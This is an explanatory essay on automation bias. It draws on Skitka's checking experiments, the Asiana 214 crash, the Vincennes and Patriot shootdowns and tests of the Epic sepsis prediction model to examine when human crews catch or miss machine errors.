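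On average, crews of one or two people missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Skitka found no significant difference between individuals and pairs on either measure.

By a rough calculation, a second person checking independently could have cut the number of missed events from 1.85 to about 0.6 out of six. Missing 1.85 of six events is a rate of 31%, and two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an advantage that large. It could easily have failed to detect a difference of less than about 0.7 errors per crew, so the second person may have helped a little.

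The experiment also tested three kinds of instruction. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges, and told others that they had to. They also required a third group to check, and explained to that group what omission and commission errors are and that people tend to rely too much on such aids. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

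Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. The prompt appeared beside both right and wrong recommendations, so it did not show which ones needed checking. The explanation of the errors did help. Crews that received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.84 for crews told only that they could check and 3.31 for crews ordered to check.

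They still followed more than two in five wrong recommendations, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors. One likely reason is that a recommendation reminds people of the warning and prompts them to check the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing reminds them, so they would have to scan the gauges constantly.

### Why the second person added so little

Each member of a pair may have left some of the checking to the other. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

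People may also leave checking to a machine. In the first experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong recommendations (0.66). But they answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

The presence of others can also make people try harder, an effect known as social facilitation. Both effects may have occurred in Skitka's pairs and cancelled each other out. The experiment measured each crew's errors as a whole, so it cannot show how often each member looked at the gauges.

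Another possible cause is that people do look at the gauges but believe the computer instead. Skitka tested this idea with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges.

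On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the students' average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the gauges or the computer. The averages were also close to zero in scenarios about a car (−0.01) and a nuclear power station (0.04).

The students did not discount the gauges when they saw both readings. Skitka concludes that people made commission errors in the flying task because they did not check the gauges before acting. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scenarios involved no joystick or time pressure, and the students were told the reliability of each source every time. Recordings of where people looked during the flying task would be stronger evidence.

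The scenarios also showed that students preferred action to inaction. In the power-station scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed while the other indicated that all was well. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated it, so students leaned towards whichever source favoured action. In the flying task, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges often implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect the same preference.

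### From students to professional pilots

The error rates of Skitka's students are a poor guide to those of airline pilots. The students had only two five-minute practice flights and took part for course credit, and their mistakes put nobody in danger. They had none of the standard callouts that airline pilots use to check each other, and no time to learn how reliable their partner was. Their aid also failed on 12 events in 100. Cockpit systems fail much less often, which gives pilots less reason to check them.

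Skitka assigned the roles of pilot and co-pilot at random, so there was also hardly any difference in authority between partners. The co-pilots had little reason to fear correcting their partners, yet the pairs did no better than individuals. A difference in rank may make matters worse, but a second person can fail to help even without one.

In a companion study at NASA Ames, professional pilots flew a simulator in crews of two. Skitka reports that automation bias was a problem for them as well. But no pilots in the study flew alone, so its results cannot show whether having a second pilot prevented any errors.

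Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attribute it largely to attention, since people busy with manual tasks spend less time looking at what a machine is handling. This fits Skitka's flying task, in which participants had to divide their attention between the joystick and the gauges. Her training result suggests that explaining the errors can make some of them less common, even if it does not prevent them.

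### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul to San Francisco hit a seawall just short of the runway with three pilots in the cockpit. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that the crew had not adequately monitored airspeed, and attributed this to workload, fatigue, reliance on automation and the crew's expectations of what the aircraft would do.

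The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777. He had 9,684 flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but only 33.5 of them were on the 777 with an instructor. The pilot monitoring, an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, was in command. A first officer sat behind them as an observer.

The accident involved the autothrottle, which controls engine power by moving the thrust levers. It acts instead of advising, so it is not strictly decision support. But like Skitka's students, the pilots had to keep watching their instruments in case the machine was not doing what they expected.

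James Albright, who annotated the accident report for other pilots, reproduces its timeline. About four miles from the runway, the aircraft was too high, and the trainee selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have set. He had recently set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the engines began to power up for a climb.

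The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD mode, in which it neither moves the levers nor controls the speed. He believed the autothrottle would take over again as soon as he let go. The aircraft hit the seawall 77 seconds later, after its speed had fallen to about 103 knots instead of the target 137.

A green box on the display marked the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it. Two NTSB investigators gave several reasons at a safety conference (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). The trainee did not announce that he was selecting the new mode, and the instructor was busy with the wing flaps at the time. The pilots were also rushing because they had to lose height and speed at the same time.

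A routine for catching such errors already existed. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe it in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* as "verbalize, verify, monitor". One pilot states the intended action, the other confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Skitka's pairs had no such routine. The Asiana crew had callouts for this purpose but did not use them consistently.

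The pilots also believed that the autothrottle was controlling their speed, so they had less reason to check it. Many others at the airline understood the system no better. Albright quotes investigators' interviews with Asiana's instructors, who gave conflicting answers about how the autothrottle would behave. One learned only after the accident that it did not protect against low speed in HOLD mode. In 2010, a test pilot for the US regulator had been alarmed to find the same behaviour in a Boeing 787. Boeing then clarified the 787's manual but did not change the 777's.

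A second pilot offers less protection when both pilots share a false belief about a machine, because they are likely to neglect the same instrument at the same time. A third pilot with that belief adds little. The calculation for Skitka's pairs assumed instead that two people miss things independently.

Their experience had given them no reason to doubt it. The trainee had previously flown the Airbus A320, and he thought the 777 had similar low-speed protection. Asiana also told its pilots to use automation as much as possible. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, an investigator's presentation on the accident, Asiana pilots usually left the autopilot on until the aircraft had descended to 1,000 feet. Pilots who followed this policy had few chances to learn what happened to the speed when they took over manually.

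The aircraft did have a low-airspeed warning, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where there is plenty of height to recover. It sounded 11 seconds before impact, at 124 feet, which was probably about the last moment when the crew could still have climbed away. A warning that works at cruising altitude still needs to be validated for the last minute before landing. The NTSB suggested that an alert for this phase may need to take account of altitude and engine response time as well as airspeed.

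### The part rank played

Rank between the instructor and the trainee was ambiguous on this flight. The instructor was in command, but the trainee had joined the airline two years before him and was sitting in the captain's seat. In the cockpit transcript, each calls the other "sir". The observer was clearly junior to both.

Albright blames a culture in Korean airlines that discourages pilots from challenging their seniors. The transcript in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013) supports this only in part. The observer warned about the aircraft's rate of descent twice in the last minute. A third warning may have come from him, but the investigators could not identify the voice. The trainee answered "yes sir" to the first warning, and the descent slowed from about 1,500 to 1,200 feet per minute, still well above the roughly 700 the crew needed.

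The most junior pilot spoke up about the descent but not the speed. He later recalled noticing at around 200 feet that the speed was low, but the transcript contains no speed warning that investigators could attribute to him. The instructor noticed the low speed at about the same height. He said "it's low" but did not call out "speed" until about seven seconds before impact.

By then the crew had passed 500 feet, where the airline's rules required them to abandon the landing. Their speed there was correct, but they were descending too fast and the engines were at idle. Deference may have contributed to their decision to continue, but it is hardly needed to explain that choice, since pilots continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing, according to industry figures cited by the NTSB.

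There is better evidence that rank delayed the decision to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) once the crew knew they were in trouble. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the trainee suggested to investigators that he had been reluctant to begin a go-around out of deference to the instructor. He said that in Korean culture such a decision belonged to the person one level higher. He also told them he had taken crew resource management training "frequently", according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

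But the instructor, who had that authority, did not act in time either. His training had never included supervising a trainee on a passenger flight while an experienced instructor watched. Rosenkrans reports that each captain believed the other was responsible for starting the go-around, possibly because company policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at about 90 feet and called "go around" two seconds before impact.

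## Air-defence crews: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews usually cannot see the aircraft they are judging, and many crew members depend on colleagues to tell them what the system shows. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board after a sailor reported the opposite of what the ship's system recorded. In 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft after the system wrongly indicated incoming missiles. Later writers often treat the *Vincennes* case as an example of too little trust in a machine and the Patriot case as an example of too much.

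### The seven minutes of Iran Air 655

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a long-range radar and computers to track aircraft and guide the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there eight days earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

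Crews identify aircraft partly by sending a coded radio signal to which the aircraft's transponder replies, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Only military aircraft use Mode II.

The ship's computer tapes preserved what Aegis recorded. The table compares figures from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) with what the crew said and did. Times are Iranian local time and distances are in nautical miles.

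| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 900 feet, 47 miles away, Mode III | The radar operators pick up the aircraft |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles, Mode III | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells the regional command that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles |
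| 10:22 | 9,200 feet, 22 miles | The aircraft passes the 20-mile point and the captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12,370 feet, 12 miles | The captain turns the firing key at 10:24:05, and the missiles hit 38 seconds later |

The F-14 report began with a signal that probably came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but he had to adjust his interrogation equipment by hand to follow it, and he left it set to the distance of the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have replied, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. US intelligence had linked the code in the reply to Iranian F-14s. A colleague interrogated the airliner again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed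 on the screen.

The crew did consider that the aircraft might be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published flight schedule at an officer's request and found no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Another officer told the captain and his adviser that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

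On USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, one operator thought the aircraft was a civilian pilgrim flight. A crew member recalled passing this on to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. *Sides* had just come under the tactical control of *Vincennes*, so a warning would have had to go to the captain of *Vincennes* and reach him within about three minutes.

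### How the wrong altitude reached the captain

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Reports to the captain were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer listed in the table, began to report that it was losing height, although his console showed it climbing. For some time he had been calling out updates whenever the command circuit was free, so that the officers would not forget the aircraft while they fought the gunboats. By the end he was reportedly shouting.

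His reports went to the captain's air-warfare adviser, who relayed the reported descent to the captain without looking at the same figures on the console in front of him. The adviser had worked with the men who were reporting, and he later told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain similarly trusted the adviser, an experienced air-defence officer. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude, so he depended on what the adviser told him.

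These men trusted each other because they had worked together, as a captain and first officer do after flying together for some days. That trust may have been well calibrated overall, but the adviser applied it to a report from a man under extreme stress, and he could have checked the report himself.

The captain had also weakened an existing check by moving air-warfare coordination to the adviser's position before the ship reached the Gulf. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying, took over the console normally used to coordinate the ship's air defence. The Department of Defense investigators concluded that the petty officer saw this officer as a weak leader and began to lead in his place. Meanwhile, the adviser was handling radio reports to the regional command, so he had less time to examine the track.

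They gave two possible explanations for the false descent. The petty officer may have been so convinced that he was watching an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit, which navy medical advisers called "scenario fulfilment". Or he may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

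Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account, but their memories are weak evidence. A fourth recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but the tapes show that it reached that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. The crew's taped radio warnings gave altitudes of 4,000 feet at 10:19 and 10,000 feet at 10:22. Some sailors were therefore reporting increasing altitudes shortly before another reported a descent, though the officers may not have been listening to the warning channels.

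The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and could have attacked from its true height. But the captain had permission to fire at 20 miles and had held back, partly because he had no sign of a fighter's radar. Some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, he decided to fire, which is consistent with Crist's view.

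### What Aegis did and did not identify

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how military cadets respond to AI targeting advice, repeats the claim and uses the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion.

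The investigation does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and replying in Mode III, but a fighter can do both. The regional command's standing instructions also required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had evidence otherwise.

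The shootdown is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because Aegis had not advised the crew that the aircraft was an airliner. Too little trust in the machine also doesn't explain the crew's first error, which was to believe one reading from their equipment, the Mode II reply, and attach it to the wrong aircraft. They then overlooked another reading, the altitude.

Still, correct data might have prevented the shootdown. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on information from Aegis. The airliner's correct altitude would have removed one of the strongest signs of an attack, though it would not have proved that the plane was harmless.

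### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its crew of two.

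The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the shootdown. Patriot's software classified tracks by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they replied to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. When the Tornado began descending towards its base, its flight path met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

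A reply in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to anyone in that mode during the flight. The most likely cause of the missing reply was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which a complete power failure would have prevented.

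The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The symbol did not show how broad the classification criteria were, so the crew could not tell from it that an ordinary landing approach might meet them. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

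The crew also could not easily get a second opinion. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules, the classification criteria and the crew's training among the factors that contributed to the accident. The failed transponder left the software without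 evidence that the Tornado was friendly, but it does not explain why a descending jet met the criteria for a missile.

### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, Army commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed.

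Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at a track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

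Nobody on the ground had decided to shoot. The precaution depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now amounted to an order to fire, and the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The Asiana pilots made a similar mistake when they assumed the autothrottle would control their speed in a mode where it did not.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

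### What tests and experience had taught

Patriot performed well against missiles in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

But in the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. If Patriot had wrongly classified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In practice, Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements. Those two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of Patriot's engagements. A test against missiles alone would show whether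 Patriot could hit them, but not how often it would mistake friendly aircraft for them.

Some of the weaknesses were already known. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

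The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode's rules were too rigid for the crowded, ambiguous airspace that Patriot monitors. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for manual control, and the guidance changed after the war. Reports of near misses with friendly aircraft also circulated, but no crew had shot one down. In Hawley's account, the Army became complacent and trusted the automatic mode more than it deserved. He urged caution in 1992, without success.

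*Vincennes* had also practised against realistic attacks. In an exercise near the Philippines two months before the shootdown, 17 aircraft attacked the ship amid ordinary air traffic. But the crew told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, the same encrypted form of IFF. Airliners do not use it, so the exercise gave the crew little practice in telling an airliner from a fighter. The ship also missed two exercises that normally prepared ships for the Gulf, because the Navy had sent it there early. Crowe described the engagement as one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle.

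Daily work in the Gulf may have reinforced the crew's expectation that the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Crews mostly challenged aircraft that already looked threatening, so these figures do not represent overall air traffic, which included more than 1,000 commercial flights across the region every week.

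*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. On *Vincennes*, the interrogation setting did not follow its target, and Patriot's missile criteria were too broad. Both problems fit this argument, but better software would not have made the adviser look at his console.

### What each crew could have checked

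The crew of *Vincennes* could easily have checked the false altitude, but not the aircraft's identity. The airliner was climbing by roughly 1,700 to 2,000 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. The adviser could have compared them from his seat. To establish that the aircraft was civilian, the crew would have needed a radio reply or someone close enough to see it. They had neither, and the captain had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

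The adviser placed too much trust in his colleagues, not in Aegis. He outranked the petty officer, so rank was no barrier to questioning him, but he lacked a habit of confirming reports that could change the decision. Crowe recommended such a habit after the shootdown, especially for reports that arrive just as the captain is about to fire.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fewer options. They made the obvious check by interrogating the aircraft, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification. Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology attribute the Patriot shootdowns partly to automation bias. They report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. That matches the British description of the crew deciding to fire on the Tornado, but the decision is not clearly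 a commission error, because the crew had little information that contradicted the system. The people who set the criteria and sent the battery out without full communications had far more time to find the problem.

In the F/A-18 case, the most useful check would have been for the director to ask which mode the batteries were in before he ordered the launchers to ready. Asking would have taken seconds, but he would have had to realise that the answer mattered. After the launch, he could still have stopped the missile if he had recognised in time that the track was false.

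### Training and control in the Army and Navy

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation. Crews can identify tracks by hand, let the software do it, or let the system fire unless somebody intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the US Navy and Army nevertheless taught their crews to treat the software differently.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army trained crews through rote drills instead of having them exercise judgement. The British inquiry likewise found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and spent little time learning to identify false alarms. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might fail and placed responsibility on the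 people using the system. Kahn and colleagues therefore describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards human decisions.

The contrast is real but less clear than they suggest. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it is not evidence of how that crew was trained. Its rule for sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following that rule would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder much as the Patriot crew treated the Tornado. The services also had different reasons for their choices. A ballistic missile may leave no time for several people to discuss it, whereas a ship's crew watching slower aircraft sometimes has minutes.

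Hawley argues that automation changes the operators' job and makes it harder to train for. They supervise a system for long periods instead of working through each engagement, and must recognise the rare moment when it is wrong. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked him how a crew could stay alert through almost 24 hours of boredom for one minute of panic. Hawley answers that having a person present is not enough. In a passage quoted by the news site Breaking Defense, he writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

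*Patriot Wars* is partly a memoir by someone whose advice the Army had ignored, so it presents the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board also called for more operator involvement and control, and for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to make this possible. It also recommended fixing Mode 4 and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crist said he would arrange to correct the instruction to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. After the loss of the Tornado, the head of Royal Air Force Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

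The Army continued to revise Patriot's software and tested a new version with users between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. A user test can reveal confusing displays or modes before combat, but holding one does not show that operators gained more control. In 2017, Hawley thought the Army still had not fully grasped why an automatic mode built for nuclear war was a poor fit for Patriot's airspace.

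## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: local testing and the ward hierarchy

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But many patients with similar early signs do not have sepsis, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic health record and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold.

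Staff on a busy ward can receive sepsis alerts on every shift and soon form an opinion of them, whereas a Patriot crew may never see a real missile. The alerts also often have to be passed up the ward hierarchy, because a nurse may see them first but a doctor has to make the diagnosis and prescribe the antibiotics.

American hospitals have introduced this software in different ways. Hundreds adopted the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, a company that sells health-record software. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with advice from the clinicians who would use it. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch for its own emergency department and had a small group of nurses pass on its warnings.

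### The first version of the Epic model

Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

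The Michigan researchers found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting cases that doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's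 definition was of little use to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

Epic disputed the study. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said the researchers had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% fall in sepsis mortality. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more sepsis cases, and it was already missing two thirds of them.

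The published figures work out to about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 hospital stays. The model flagged 181 of those stays, of which 22 involved sepsis and 159 did not, and it missed the other 44 cases. About 12% of its alerts were therefore correct.

Nurses also had almost no reason to feel reassured when the model did not flag a patient. Of the 819 patients it did not flag, 44 (5.4%) had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

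Many of the correct alerts were also for patients whom doctors treated promptly anyway. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or about one in 38, had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and they made up about five in every 1,000 stays.

### Later tests of the second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The researchers tested both versions on the same 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. Across those systems, the AUC ranged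 from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

Two hospital groups in the Boston area ran the second version without showing staff its output. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard copy, without local adjustment, on 31,951 visits and stays at Tufts Medicine.

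The table converts the results of all these tests into numbers per 1,000 visits or stays.

| Version and place | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 22 | 159 | 44 | 12% |
| Second version, Michigan | 25 | about 165 | 16 | 13% |
| Second version, Oregon | 38 | about 110 | 26 | 26% |
| Second version, Emory (Georgia) | 21 | about 60 | 14 | 25% |
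| Second version, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 11 | about 40 | 7 | 20% |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 24 | 188 | 5 | 11% |
| Second version, Tufts | 20 | 120 | 12 | 15% |

In the rows for Michigan, Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth, the second version catches 60% of cases because the researchers set each site's threshold to produce that result. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody there would have known without a local test.

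The second version is clearly better than the first, since it did better on the same patients at all four systems. But the improvement is smaller than it looks in the table, because the 2021 study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while the later ones included people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to rule out. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, whose cases are harder to tell apart.

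The table also leaves out some missed cases. The second version needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70), not 60%. Staff may have recognised many of them as very ill on arrival, but the software could not have helped.

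The silent tests are more convincing in one respect, because staff in the four-system study saw the alerts. An alert can lead a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the second version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison does not show how much sepsis would have been recorded without any alerts.

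Doctors also disagree about what counts as sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the same group of patients had 5,832 sepsis cases under one standard definition, 3,881 under a second and 2,366 under a third. A claim that software warned of sepsis hours in advance depends on when the sepsis began, which is hard to establish even under a single definition. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which reviewers of hospital records agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases.

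This uncertainty also makes it harder for staff to learn from experience. Unlike a pilot, who usually finds out quickly whether a warning was right, a doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert and sees the patient recover may never know whether the patient had sepsis.

### Why staff stop responding

Sepsis alerts are mostly false because sepsis is uncommon. Let *π* be the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of them whom the software flags, and *f* the share of other patients whom it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are true is then

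*sπ ÷ [sπ + f(1 − π)]*

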